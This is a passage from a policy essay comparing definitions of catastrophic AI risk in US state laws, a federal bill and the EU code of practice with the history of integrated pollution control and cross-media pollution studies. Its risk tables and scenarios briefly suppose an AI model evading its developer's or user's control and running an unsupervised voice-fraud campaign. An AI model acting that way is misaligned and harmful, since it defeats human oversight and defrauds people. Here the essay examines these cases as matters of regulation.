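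| Single incident required | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Help with weapons | "Expert-level" help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Same | Same | Help "not publicly available" with those weapons or a cyber weapon |
| Acts without meaningful human oversight | Cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft | Same | Same | Same |
| Evading control of developer or user | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
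| Excluded risks | Publicly accessible information; lawful federal activity; harm with other software to which the model did not materially contribute | Same | Same | Same |
| "Large" developer | Annual revenue over $500 million | Same | Same | Over three years, revenue over $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development |

Suppose a criminal gang used a model to write a computer worm, released it themselves and caused $3 billion of damage. The state laws would not normally treat this as a catastrophic risk, because their weapons clause does not mention software and their cyberattack clause applies only when the model acts without human oversight. The federal bill includes the words "cyber weapon", so it would cover the model's help if that help was not publicly available.

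That condition could also make the federal bill narrower. If several free chatbots already gave the same help, a developer might argue that it was publicly available. The states' only test is whether the help was expert-level, and their exclusion for public information does not apply to information available only from other foundation models. The FRONTIER Act has the same exclusion, but its weapons clause adds the separate condition, and the bill does not explain how the two provisions interact.

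Commentators' summaries can make the definitions look wider than they are. For example, Davis Wright Tremaine lists fraud among the crimes in the Illinois law, but the statute mentions only theft by false pretence.

These laws therefore also list specific risks. They cover many more uses of a model than a law on companion chatbots does, and they put duties on the developer before anyone is hurt. But once a large developer had dealt with weapons, crimes its model might commit unsupervised, and loss of control, the laws would not require it to assess any other way the model could kill a thousand people.

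### Systemic risk in the European Union

The EU AI Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of their actual or reasonably foreseeable effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the businesses and products that rely on the model. The definition doesn't list the routes by which harm could occur or set a figure for deaths or damage.

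The definition leaves the kind of harm open but is much stricter about its source. If older and weaker models could do the same damage just as easily, the risk is arguably not specific to the most advanced ones. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's code of practice on safety and security regard this limit to the most advanced models as the core of the definition. In a statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of that part of the code, they say they had only about 5 to 15 companies in mind. They urged the European Commission to enforce the duties only for risks specific to the frontier of capabilities.

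The code is a voluntary means of complying with the Act, so a company that does not sign it must show in some other way that it meets its legal duties. Signatories must always assess four specified risks, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists as follows:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats;
- loss of control;
- cyber offence;
- harmful manipulation.

The first three largely overlap with the American list. The fourth has no counterpart there, although theft might cover a manipulative model that stole money by deception.

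Signatories must then look for other systemic risks. They list possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society, and decide which of them their model poses. *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), by ALLAI, a Dutch organisation that promotes responsible AI, gives major accidents, threats to critical sectors and harm to democratic processes as examples. Signatories analyse each risk they identify and decide whether its level is acceptable. If it is not, they must add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

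Several of the code's recitals, its introductory principles, encourage companies to look for a wide range of risks. Under one, signatories should read the code in light of its purpose, because AI is developing so quickly. Under another, the precautionary principle applies to risks for which scientific data are still poor, and companies should take account of where current trends in research and adoption are heading. An American developer can stop considering a possible danger if it does not match the list in the statute, whereas a signatory to the European code has to justify its judgement that a danger is not systemic.

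The European approach gives companies less certainty. Two careful companies could search in good faith and produce different lists, and neither could be sure that the regulator would accept its own. Defenders of harm-specific laws object to broad duties for this reason, and the American statutes avoid much of the problem by naming the routes.

### A fraud with 100,000 victims

Suppose a frontier model calls 100,000 people, imitates the voice of a relative and persuades each of them to send $20,000. It makes the calls over several months, to different cities, and no human supervises them. The total loss is $2 billion, twice the American threshold, and the conduct is theft by false pretence, so the case meets two parts of the American definition.

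If each deception counts as a separate incident, the fraud does not meet the single-incident requirement, and none of the four American definitions would cover it. Each deception costs $20,000, which is one fifty-thousandth of the $1 billion threshold. None of the texts defines "incident", so a prosecutor could argue that one model running one campaign is one incident. That argument would fail if hundreds of unconnected swindlers had each used the model. Because people directed the model, that case would probably also fall outside the clause on unsupervised conduct.

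The June draft of the federal bill would probably have covered the unsupervised version, because it allowed separate losses to be added together. The EU definition probably covers it too, if the victims are in Europe and the fraud depends on a skill that only the most advanced models have, such as holding a convincing conversation for an hour. If a cheap older model could commit the fraud just as well, the company could argue that the risk is not systemic.

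Supporters of the American approach can fairly say that this is the right result. They want to leave harms made up of many moderate losses to ordinary law. Fraud is already a crime, the police can pursue it case by case, and banks can sometimes recover the money. But the single-incident requirement also applies to deaths. If a model's bad medical advice killed 500 people one at a time, in different towns, no single incident would have killed more than 50, and nobody could undo the deaths.

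### A blackout under human supervision

In the second example, engineers at several electricity companies use the same frontier model to recommend network settings, and they review and approve each recommendation. The model has an undetected flaw in how it handles an unusual combination of heat and demand, and one afternoon it gives all the companies the same bad advice. One line fails, the extra load overwhelms others, and the blackout spreads across a whole region. Two hundred people die as hospitals and cooling systems lose power.

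This single incident causes four times the required number of deaths, but it fits none of the American routes. The model did not help to make a weapon. It acted under human oversight, and an honest mistake would not ordinarily be murder or assault if a person made it. It also did not evade anyone's control, since it did what the engineers asked and they accepted its answer. California, New York, Illinois and the FRONTIER Act would therefore not require the developer's framework to cover the risk.

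If the blackout happened in Europe, it would fit the EU code's examples of major accidents and threats to critical sectors. If the developer knew that electricity companies might rely on the model, it would have a strong reason to consider such a failure before release. The developer could still object that weaker models make mistakes too. The best answer is that engineers would not trust a weaker model with the task, so the danger comes from the advanced model's abilities. A regulator or court would have to accept that reading.

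In this example, only the developer could have found the flaw once and repaired it for every customer. Supporters of the American statutes might leave the case to electricity regulators, who know how blackouts spread and can require the companies that run the network to have backup systems. But those regulators are less well placed to find a flaw that several companies share because they all bought the same model.

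### Narrow definitions and political support

The main defence of these definitions is that legislatures will pass narrow laws. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required annual independent audits, safety measures before training began and the ability to shut a model down completely. It would also have set penalties of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used for training, and up to 30 per cent for later violations. Newsom vetoed it in 2024. He signed a milder successor, SB 53, on 29 September 2025 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) described SB 53 as "much narrower than its predecessor" and recorded a Senate vote of 37 to 0 on an earlier version of it.

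New York went through something similar. Legislators passed a RAISE Act that would have prohibited the release of models posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. Governor Kathy Hochul threatened to veto the bill or replace its text with California's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) describes her proposal as a complete rewrite, which legislative leaders strengthened before she signed. The maximum fine for a first violation fell to $1 million. Pozza, Scott and White (2026), in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, report that she has since signed the final version.

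The Illinois bill used California's definition from the start of its final passage. The House voted 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, according to AnIntent (2026), which credits NBC News for the figures.

This record gives more support for keeping duties modest than for keeping the list of harms short. Both legislatures passed the stronger bills, but the governors resisted them. Most of what the governors removed concerned audits, deadlines, fines and bans on release. SB 1047's list of harms ended with a general category for other grave harms of comparable severity. Newsom's stated objection to the bill was that it singled out the largest models regardless of whether they were used in high-risk settings. Nobody has tested whether SB 53 would have passed with that general category in it.

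A second defence of a precise list is that it limits officials' discretion. This matters more as the powers attached to the definition grow. In California the definition mostly determines what companies must assess, publish and report. Under the FRONTIER Act it would also determine when the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model. If the law allowed suspension for any large harm to society, a hostile administration might use it against a company whose chatbot gave unwelcome answers about an election. A list of weapons, crimes and loss of control would make such misuse much harder. The argument is weaker for a duty only to look for dangers, because a company that examines an unlisted risk and finds nothing loses only some time and money.

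Supporters also say that legislators can start with a narrow law and widen it later, and there is some evidence for this. Less than a year after SB 53 became law, Illinois added the annual independent audits that California had dropped. The FRONTIER Act adds cyber weapons to the states' list. According to SB 53's own findings, smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation.

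Critics reply that a weak first law can become the standard for everyone. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argued that California would have to rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions to enforce SB 53. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* objects that the law only gets companies to disclose their intentions. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), a safety group similarly complained that the June federal draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

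The history of the definition gives the critics some support. New York and Illinois strengthened other parts of California's law but left its three routes unchanged, and the federal sponsors added the single-incident requirement that their draft had omitted. Companies now have a reason to resist changes in any one state, because a common definition lets them prepare one assessment for all three states.

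The FRONTIER Act could make widening harder still. It would stop states from imposing new transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties on developers for catastrophic risk. If Illinois then required developers to assess the risk of supervised blackouts, a court would have to decide whether the law dealt with catastrophic risk and was barred, or dealt with a different risk that Congress had left to the states.

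## The case for one regime covering every harm from the same source

Supporters of a single regime want each developer to have one set of duties covering every serious harm its models could cause. Courts would then not need to decide whether a blackout that happened under human supervision was a catastrophic risk. Environmental lawyers developed the theory behind this for factories in the 1970s and 1980s and called it integrated pollution control.

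### One source and several regulators

The theory starts from the polluting plant rather than the air or river it pollutes. In *Integrating Thoughtways*, Guruswamy (1989) argued that the Environmental Protection Agency should return to Nixon's original aim of treating the environment as one system, and should trace the effects of pollution back to their sources. He credited the statutes of the 1970s with impressive gains but thought they had missed their goals at a mounting cost.

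Frances Irwin of the Conservation Foundation, an American research group, described the faults of separate laws in EPA Journal's *Protecting the Earth* (1989). Some sewage works had become major air polluters because they cleaned their water by letting volatile chemicals evaporate. Irwin also thought that separate laws slowed the discovery of new dangers. No office was responsible for asking where chlorofluorocarbons ended up, so nobody acted promptly on the damage these gases did to the ozone layer.

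Separate laws may also waste money. Irwin cited research suggesting that a new coal-fired power station costs much less to build and run if engineers design its pollution controls as one system, instead of adding a device for each law. The saving was plausible, but Hersh (1996), in *A Review of Integrated Pollution Control Efforts in Selected Countries*, found no firm evidence that integrated permits had reduced companies' costs.

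In Britain the Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution, a body of independent advisers, reached similar conclusions in its fifth report (January 1976). Most of the air pollution officials it interviewed had no contact with their counterparts in water and waste, and some presented this as a strength. Lord Flowers, who chaired the inquiry, gave an example in a House of Lords debate (Hansard, 1983). A petrochemical company had built its works far from any homes, and some years later a housing estate went up beside it. The local authority's housing and pollution officials had not consulted each other and, when the commission asked why, said that no regulation required them to.

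### The best practicable environmental option

British air inspectors had long required factories to use the "best practicable means" of controlling their fumes, taking account of cost, local conditions and available technology. Inspectors applying this test asked how a factory could put less into the air. The Royal Commission proposed a wider test, the "best practicable environmental option", under which inspectors would also ask whether it would be better to put the waste into water or onto land, or to change the manufacturing process.

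Britain's Environmental Protection Act of 1990 later adopted the idea. Hersh reports that official guidance defined the best option as the one that does least harm to the environment as a whole, at acceptable cost, in the long and short term. To find it, an inspector has to know what the process releases, where each substance will travel and how much the air, soil or river can absorb. The inspector must then compare the alternatives, including other raw materials.

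Lord Ashby, the commission's first chairman, told the Lords that air inspectors already did this informally. Two London power stations, Bankside and Battersea, had washed sulphur dioxide out of their flue gases with river water, which polluted the Thames. Their operators consulted the inspectors, then stopped the washing and relied on tall chimneys. Ashby thought neither solution good but preferred the chimneys. Baroness Robson later complained in the same debate that Britain's tall chimneys had cleaned its own air by sending acid rain to Scandinavia. A regulator that considers air and water together can still choose badly if it ignores the people downwind.

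The commission wanted a single inspectorate to apply the new test. The government took almost seven years to reply, and its statement, printed in Hansard (1982), wholly supported the concept but rejected the inspectorate. Lord Skelmersdale defended that decision in 1983, saying that companies seldom had a real choice between discharging to air, water or land, and that where they did, the best choice depended on local conditions. He also said that local committees already brought the officials together, and that the existing arrangements were new and deserved a chance. Flowers doubted that voluntary consultation would work except in trivial cases that hardly needed it.

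### A draft law to replace nine others

The Conservation Foundation drafted a single pollution statute for the United States, with partial funding from the Environmental Protection Agency. The 200-page draft merged nine laws, including those on air, water, waste, pesticides and toxic substances. It would have created a Cabinet department organised by task, such as research or enforcement, rather than by medium, such as air or water.

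According to EPA Journal, a single standard, preventing "unreasonable risk", would have governed every decision. Officials would have weighed six factors: the risk, the cost and who bore it, the effect on innovation, the availability of substitutes, feasibility and the effect on other countries. Each major plant would have needed an integrated permit, which could have limited, for instance, the total pounds of the solvent toluene that it released by all routes. To get the permit, the company would have had to use the available methods to reduce its pollution as far as was practical.

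The draft also made it illegal to discharge any pollutant without a permit unless the law expressly exempted the pollutant or its source. A company would have needed a permit to discharge a new chemical from the first day, even if no legislator had heard of it. Under the usual approach of listing prohibited substances, a new chemical is legal until somebody adds it to the list.

### The same argument for AI

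In AI the common source is the model or the company that develops it. Suppose an update causes a popular model to misread dates, taking 4 May for 5 April. A bank's software then records on-time payments as late, a clinic's AI assistant books scans for the wrong month, and a benefits office rejects valid claims. The financial regulator, the health regulator and the benefits ombudsman each receive a few complaints and blame the product those complaints are about. Only the developer could see that the three sets of errors have the same cause.

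The argument about totals applies less well to AI. A child who breathes lead from traffic and drinks it from old pipes gets one combined dose, so somebody has to add up the sources. A libel and an unfair loan decision do not add up in this way, even if the same model produced both. The case for a single AI regime therefore depends more on shared causes than on accumulated harm.

People who favour regulation at the source may mean any of three designs. Suppose a company trains a very large model, which it uses only in its own laboratory, and sells hospitals a small, cheap version for sorting patients by urgency. A second firm sells hospitals a rival tool that it built from scratch with little computing power.

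- A law on models attaches duties to each model with certain properties. With a computing threshold, it would cover the large model but might miss the small version, and it would miss the rival tool.
- A law on developers attaches duties to the company. It could cover the large model, the small version, the laboratory's security and its internal experiments, but it would not reach the second firm if that firm was too small, or the hospitals.
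- A single law on all AI uses would cover both companies and the hospitals.

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue for regulating developers. They would apply duties to large companies at the frontier, identified by a measure such as spending on AI research and development, instead of waiting for a particular model to cross a computing threshold. The computing used to train a model has become a weaker guide to what it can do, because developers also improve performance by letting models compute for longer when they answer. Some dangers arise from how a company behaves, including how well it guards its technical secrets and what it does with models it has not released. A spending test would also spare small firms. The FRONTIER Act combines a spending test with a computing threshold.

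Britain's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a law with one regulator for the whole AI supply chain, which is closer to a single law on all AI uses. In 2023 the American senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a licensing plan that mixed the designs. It would have required licences for advanced general-purpose models and for models in high-risk uses such as facial recognition.

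Choosing whom to regulate does not settle which harms the law covers. California's SB 53 puts duties on developers, but its definition of catastrophic risk covers only three routes to harm. If a legislature adopted Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach but kept those three routes, the law would still omit the supervised blackout. The full integrationist position needs both a duty on the source and an open-ended definition of harm.

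### Comparing unlike harms

A regulator responsible for every harm has to compare harms of different kinds. Erling (2001), in *Approaches to Integrated Pollution Control*, calls this comparison the main obstacle to a truly integrated permit, because air, water and land have no common measure. Terry Davies, who worked on the Conservation Foundation's draft, believed that numerical estimates of risk might provide one. The legal scholars James Krier and Mark Brownstein strongly disagreed. Moving a chemical from air to water can change who is exposed to it, which organs it damages and how large a dose does harm, so risk is hard to estimate even for a single substance.

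AI harms are at least as varied. Suppose a developer could make its model refuse more questions about medicines. Fewer teenagers would receive dangerous advice about overdoses, but more people caring for a sick parent would get no help with the parent's medicines. An official responsible for child safety would probably support the change, and a health official might oppose it. A single regulator would have to weigh the two harms against each other without an agreed unit for comparing them.

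Integrationists can reply that the developer already makes this comparison, usually in private, whenever it adjusts the model. Separate regulators influence the result without seeing all of it. Under the Conservation Foundation's draft, officials would use judgement and give the greatest weight to an action's benefits, without having to quantify everything. This is a good answer to the demand for a formula, though it leaves the regulator with a great deal of discretion.

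An agency could also avoid the comparison by putting separate air, water and waste conditions into one document. Erling found that many innovative American permits did only this. Such a permit reduces paperwork but loses most of the benefits expected in theory. An AI regulator with separate teams for fraud, health and child safety, each writing its own rules, could have the same problem.

In 1973 the political scientist Charles Lindblom made a more general objection, which Erling quotes. Lindblom accepted that everything in the environment is connected, but thought it a fallacy to conclude that government should deal with all the connections at once. There are too many for anyone to manage under one policy. His objection is much stronger against a single law on all AI uses than against a law on a few developers. The Royal Commission wanted its inspectorate to handle only works with difficult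 pollution problems, and Ashby said the water and waste authorities would have kept their powers.

### Discretion and shared failure

Broad discretion gives companies more to gain by winning over the regulator. British officials and members of the Royal Commission worried that inspectors would judge the best option subjectively, and that the public would not accept their decisions. Before integration, a site inspection often meant an inspector "popping in for a cup of tea", according to one source that Hersh cites. Parliament responded by creating a public register of applications, permits and monitoring data. But companies could keep commercially confidential information out of it, and the rules did not require them to publish reports on whether they had made promised improvements.

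A regulator of frontier developers would be especially exposed to lobbying, because it would deal with a handful of companies that know far more about their models than it does. Supporters of a single regime can fairly answer that narrow statutes attract lobbying too, and that companies then focus on how each statute's list is worded. If the regulator published its decisions with reasons, outsiders could at least see what it had traded away, but only if the law limited what companies could keep secret.

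A single regime could also fail on every harm at once. Suppose an agency has a one in five chance of becoming useless, through a hostile appointment or a budget cut. If one agency covers every harm, the chance of losing all protection is also one in five. It falls to one in 125 if three agencies each cover a third of the harms and fail independently, although the average loss of protection is 20 per cent in both cases. In practice, the difference in the risk of losing all protection is smaller, because one president or prime minister can weaken several agencies together.

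American environmentalists had a similar fear in the mid-1990s. According to Hersh, they suspected that integration was a cover for weaker standards, and they were reluctant to reopen the statutes under the Congress elected in 1994. The best reply is to add source-based duties without repealing the older laws, much as the Royal Commission proposed. The older laws would then provide a second line of defence, though the rules would be less simple for companies than under a merger.

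### Why Congress kept the separate statutes

Irwin presented the Conservation Foundation's draft as a research tool rather than a bill. Neither it nor any of the other proposals for an integrated statute became law, and Erling thought in 2001 that none was likely to. The Federation of American Scientists' *Rebuilding Environmental Governance* cites a study that listed 34 major efforts to rethink American environmental law between 1985 and 2014. Most lacked political support and were never carried out.

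Hersh attributes much of this to political incentives. Each newly discovered danger, such as the toxic waste dumps of the late 1970s, gave members of Congress another chance to win credit by passing a separate law. People had campaigned for years for clean air and clean water, but the movement of pollutants between the two was too technical to arouse the same feeling. Lobbyists, environmental groups and citizens had also learned to challenge decisions under the existing statutes, and would have had to start again under a merged law. The division of work among congressional committees also helped keep the laws separate.

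Guruswamy expected a new comprehensive statute to face "insuperable obstacles", so he proposed that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) use an existing law, the Toxic Substances Control Act, which is not limited to one medium such as air or water. But Erling points out that the Act does not override the air, water and waste laws. Where a risk falls under another agency's law, the EPA can only send that agency a report.

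The obstacles differed from place to place. Illinois passed an Environmental Protection Act in 1970 that brought scattered powers into one programme, according to Currie (1975), in *Rulemaking under the Illinois Pollution Law*. The Act passed at the height of public enthusiasm, and the system it replaced was, in Currie's word, "somnolent", so there was probably less to defend. Britain created its unified inspectorate in 1987, after industry had dropped its opposition. Companies had come to want a level playing field and some protection from European rules they considered irrational, and the government wanted green votes before an election.

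Merging AI laws now would be easier than merging pollution laws was by 1989, because AI law is still young and few officials or campaigners have built careers around the state frontier laws. But the political rewards that Hersh described also favour narrow AI laws. A teenager's death gave California's legislators a clear reason to strengthen the chatbot law, whereas people are unlikely to come to a hearing about a model that misreads dates in a bank, a clinic and a benefits office.

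## Does regulating one outlet push harm into another?

Supporters of a single regime argue that separate laws move harm around instead of reducing it. For pollution, the argument begins with a mass balance, an account of where each tonne of a substance goes.

Suppose a coal-fired power station sends 100 tonnes of sulphur dioxide up its chimney each year. A new air rule makes it install a wet scrubber, which sprays the exhaust with water and an alkaline material such as limestone. EPA's *Flue Gas Desulfurization* (2020), a technical fact sheet, puts the removal rate of wet scrubbers at more than 90 per cent. If this one removes exactly 90 per cent, 10 tonnes still reach the air and the other 90 leave as sludge or wastewater. The station cannot make the sulphur disappear, because sulphur is an element. For any element, over a year:

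amount entering the plant = amount released to air + amount released to water + amount put on land + amount sold in products

A scrubber reduces the release to air. If the station keeps burning the same coal, the last three amounts must together rise by as much as the release to air falls. The solid waste also weighs more than the gas removed, because the sulphur dioxide combines with calcium, oxygen and water. Ninety tonnes of sulphur dioxide make about 240 tonnes of gypsum.

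The station can avoid the problem by producing less of the pollutant, for example by switching to lower-sulphur coal. A plant can also destroy some pollutants. Burning a solvent breaks up its molecules, though it adds carbon dioxide to the air. Burning cannot destroy mercury or arsenic because they are elements.

A mass balance measures weight, which is a poor guide to damage. Manufacturers use some coal waste in wallboard and cement, according to SBA Office of Advocacy's *EPA Extends Comment Period for Coal Combustion Residuals Disposal Regulations* (2026), and gypsum in a wall does far less harm than the gas it came from. Air controls can also reduce water pollution. Resources for the Future, an American research institute, attributes between 10 and 40 per cent of the nitrogen building up in Chesapeake Bay to nitrogen oxides from the air, so a stricter limit on car exhausts would help the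 bay as well.

### Coal plants after the air rules

American power companies have used scrubbers since the early 1970s, but they became widespread only after Congress amended the Clean Air Act in 1990. ORSANCO's *Investigation of Mercury and Methyl Mercury Discharges from Flue Gas Desulfurization Systems* (2017) reports that by 2013 almost every coal plant on the Ohio River had a scrubber. ORSANCO, an interstate commission that protects the river, investigated partly out of concern that mercury caught in the chimneys was ending up in the water.

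EPA's water limits for the industry had not kept up with the spread of scrubbers. The agency had last revised them in 1982, and its *Final Detailed Study Report* (2009) found that scrubber use had grown greatly since then. Scrubber wastewater contained significant levels of arsenic, mercury and selenium, which build up in living things. Most plants treated it by letting it stand in ponds, where solids sank with some of the metals, but dissolved metals flowed out with the water. Many plants also washed their ash into ponds, and most of those discharged the overflow. Newer units usually handled fly ash, the fine ash carried in the exhaust, without water, because the rules for new plants banned discharging the water used to wash it away. Their owners sold the ash or buried it, so the water rule had shifted some of the waste onto land.

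*Cleansing the Air at the Expense of Waterways* (Duhigg, 2009), a *New York Times* article, describes pollution moving from air to water at Hatfield's Ferry, a power station in south-western Pennsylvania. Five states had sued the owner, Allegheny Energy, over the station's smoke. The company installed scrubbers to trap more than 150,000 tons of pollutants a year and switched them on in June 2009. It then began discharging tens of thousands of gallons of scrubber wastewater a day into the Monongahela River, which supplies drinking water to 350,000 people.

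Allegheny replied that it had built a $25 million treatment plant, that a lined landfill held the solids, and that the river would dilute the rest to safe levels. Its executives conceded that the treatment plant did not remove all the dissolved metals. Duhigg documents the transfer but does not show that anyone became ill from the water.

The Clean Water Act required Hatfield's Ferry to have a permit, and Pennsylvania proposed limits on some chemicals in the plant's wastewater. But the state set none for arsenic, chromium or nickel, and the federal limits for the industry's main wastewater streams covered only suspended solids, oil and grease. A defender of single-medium statutes could fairly answer that the remedy for this gap was to extend the Act's limits to those metals.

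The best-known coal waste disaster is less closely connected to air rules. On 22 December 2008, a dike failed at the Tennessee Valley Authority's Kingston plant, and about 5.4 million cubic yards of coal ash spread over some 300 acres and into the Emory River. EPA's *Basic Information* page on the spill describes a wave of water and ash that destroyed three homes and ruptured a gas line. The material was fly ash rather than scrubber sludge, so the spill shows the danger of storing what chimney filters catch but is not evidence about sulphur controls.

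EPA's *Kingston Coal Ash Release Site Project Completion Fact Sheet* (2014) puts the cost of the six-year recovery project at $1.178 billion. The Tennessee Valley Authority used 41,000 railcars to ship 4 million tons of ash to a landfill in Alabama. Ash that might once have gone up a chimney in Tennessee had gone into a pond, then a river, and finally a landfill in another state. By 2014 the river's ecosystem had essentially recovered.

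In April 2015 the EPA set national standards for the ponds and landfills that hold captured coal ash, which had been exempt from much of the federal waste law. The standards left out disused ponds at closed plants, but a court rejected that exemption in 2018, according to *Final Rule*, an EPA web page on the later amendments. In 2024 the agency extended the rules to those ponds and to ash deposited elsewhere on regulated sites. In February 2026 it gave companies until 2031 to install groundwater monitoring for these other deposits. Two months later it proposed to rescind all the requirements for these deposits as "infeasible and impractical" (EPA, 2026). In June it extended the comment period on its proposals, the SBA Office of Advocacy reports.

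EPA's *Effluent Limitations Guidelines and Standards* (2025) describes a similar history for the water limits. In November 2015 the agency issued the first federal limits on toxic metals in the industry's largest wastewater streams. In 2020 it relaxed the limit on selenium in scrubber wastewater and tightened the one on mercury. In 2024 it required most plants to stop discharging scrubber wastewater. In December 2025 it moved the final deadline from 2029 to 2034, citing equipment delays and rising demand for electricity, partly from data centres. If the new date holds, the ban will take full effect 44 years after the air law that made scrubbers common.

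### Studies of many plants

The coal plants show that cross-media transfer can happen, but not how often. Economists have looked for it in the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal register in which large plants report how much of each listed chemical they release to air, water and land.

*Cross-Media Pollution* (Sigman, 1996) used the register's data for 1987 to 1990 to study chlorinated solvents, which factories use for tasks such as degreasing metal. Limits on air emissions were associated with less solvent waste as well, perhaps because plants were using less solvent. But when the cost of managing hazardous waste rose, plants released more solvent into the air. Solvents evaporate easily, so releasing them this way can be cheaper than paying for disposal.

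Michael Greenstone's 2003 paper on the iron and steel industry between 1987 and 1997 compared plants in counties that exceeded a federal air limit, where regulators are much stricter, with plants in counties that met it. Stricter regulation was associated with lower total releases of the regulated pollutants. Releases to air and to all other media fell by about the same amount, so he found little evidence that plants had moved pollution into water or the ground. He had no data on the plants' steel output, though there were signs that pollution per tonne had also fallen.

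Gibson (2019), in *Regulation-Induced Pollution Substitution*, reached the opposite conclusion using data from many industries. Plants that came under air regulation increased their water emissions by 105 per cent, and their ratio of water to air emissions rose by 177 per cent. Tighter rules on an average plant also raised air emissions at the same firm's unregulated plants by 11 per cent.

The ratio of water to air emissions can rise even when water pollution doesn't. Suppose a plant releases 60 tonnes to air and 10 to water. If it halves its air emissions and changes nothing else, the ratio doubles. The 105 per cent rise in water emissions is a better measure of what happened to the water, but its effect on total releases depends on the starting amounts. In this plant it would mean another 10.5 tonnes in the river, so if the air rule had removed 20 tonnes from the chimney, total releases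 would still have fallen by 9.5 tonnes. These proportions are realistic, because air emissions in Gibson's data were on average about six times water emissions.

Production can also move abroad. Hanna (2006), in *U.S. Environmental Regulation and FDI*, examined American multinationals between 1966 and 1999 and found that the Clean Air Act amendments caused regulated firms to increase their foreign assets by 5.3 per cent. A firm that builds its next factory overseas moves the activity itself to a place with lighter rules, rather than transferring a pollutant such as sulphur from one outlet to another.

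### Reasons for the different findings

Greenstone and Gibson disagree partly about which plants to count as regulated. Gibson (2016), in *Regulation-induced pollution substitution*, an earlier version of the same study, explains that a county breaks a limit when a single air monitor records too much pollution. Regulators then concentrate on the plants near that monitor. Gibson found that air emissions fell only at plants within about a kilometre of such a monitor, so he treated only those plants as regulated. Greenstone had counted every plant in the county.

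County totals can hide a large effect at a single plant. Suppose a county has ten similar plants, and regulators put pressure only on the one beside the monitor. If that plant doubles its water emissions and the other nine stay the same, the county's total rises by just 10 per cent, which ordinary year-to-year variation could easily conceal.

Earlier studies also tended to measure yearly changes instead of levels. If a plant halves its air emissions in one year and then holds them steady for nine, its average annual cut is only about 5 per cent of its original emissions, even though it pollutes half as much as before throughout those nine years. When Gibson defined regulation by county, or measured yearly changes, his estimates were small, like the earlier ones.

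Gibson's method assumes that officials did not place monitors near plants that were about to change their behaviour for other reasons. He tested this assumption and found no sign that it was wrong. However, when he redrew the one-kilometre boundary at some other distances, the rise in water emissions was no longer statistically significant. His study is good evidence that transfer occurs, but the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

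Changes in reporting may matter too. Releases recorded in the register rose sixfold between 1990 and 1991 because Congress had required companies to report more. Gibson left out the years before 1992. Greenstone included them, although comparing counties in the same year should remove much of the distortion.

*From Air to Water*, a conference abstract by Xiang, Fan and Yu, suggests that the method of control matters. In 2001 China selected certain cities for stricter air policy. The study used data for 1998 to 2005 to compare heavily polluting manufacturers covered by the policy with others that were not, before and after the change. Sulphur dioxide emissions at the regulated firms fell by 15.9 per cent, while their chemical oxygen demand, a standard measure of water pollution, rose by 11.0 per cent.

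Most of the increase in water pollution came from firms that had added equipment such as wet scrubbers at the end of their process. Firms that changed the production process cut sulphur dioxide without the extra water pollution. This fits the mass balance and Sigman's finding that air limits could reduce solvent waste, if the plants had responded by using less solvent. The abstract's first two results imply that the ratio of water to air pollution rose by about a third, but it reports a rise of 11.4 per cent, so the estimates probably use different samples or definitions.

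### Limits of toxic-release data

The register covers only larger plants, and companies usually estimate their releases with engineering models instead of measuring them. It also leaves out sulphur dioxide, carbon monoxide and nitrogen dioxide, so researchers cannot use it to trace sulphur from a chimney to an ash pond.

The biggest limitation of the release data is that they record pounds of chemicals, not the damage they do. If a plant releases 1,000 pounds less dust to the air and 20 pounds more mercury to a river, its total falls by 980 pounds, but the people who eat the fish may be worse off. Researchers can multiply each chemical by a toxicity weight, but Gibson notes that the weights for a single chemical can differ a thousandfold depending on the method, and that some chemicals have none. When he applied weights, the estimated increase in water pollution was larger but much less precise.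 He also found signs that firms had moved some of their most toxic releases to waste piles and to water discharged off site. Even with perfect weights, a researcher would need to know who drank the water or breathed the air to estimate the harm.

None of these studies shows that air regulation did more harm than good. Gibson cites an EPA estimate that the Clean Air Act's benefits between 1970 and 1990 were worth $22 trillion. He thinks the costs of shifting pollution to other outlets are probably smaller, though they could still be large in absolute terms.

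### Harm is not conserved

The mass balance has no counterpart in AI, because blocking harmful requests to one model can reduce the total number that succeed, even if some users switch to another model. Suppose 100 people ask a chatbot to write convincing scam emails, and its developer starts blocking 90 of the requests. If 60 of the 90 people give up and 30 get the emails from another model, the number of successful requests falls from 100 to 40.

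If a safeguard blocks *B* harmful attempts and a share *d* of them succeed by another route, it prevents *B*(1 − *d*) of them. Here *B* is 90 and *d* is one third, so the safeguard prevents 60. For captured sulphur, *d* is always one if measured in tonnes, but not necessarily if measured in damage. For AI misuse, *d* depends on how determined people are and what else they can use. The safeguard could even increase the harm if the 30 scams that succeeded by another route used a tool that did more damage per scam, or one whose supplier didn't monitor for fraud.

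The shifts that Gibson and Hanna found between sites are a better guide to AI than the sludge from a scrubber, because they depend on cost. Gibson treats regulation as an increase in the price of polluting the air. In the simplest version of his model, where *W* and *A* are water and air emissions and *p* is the price of each,

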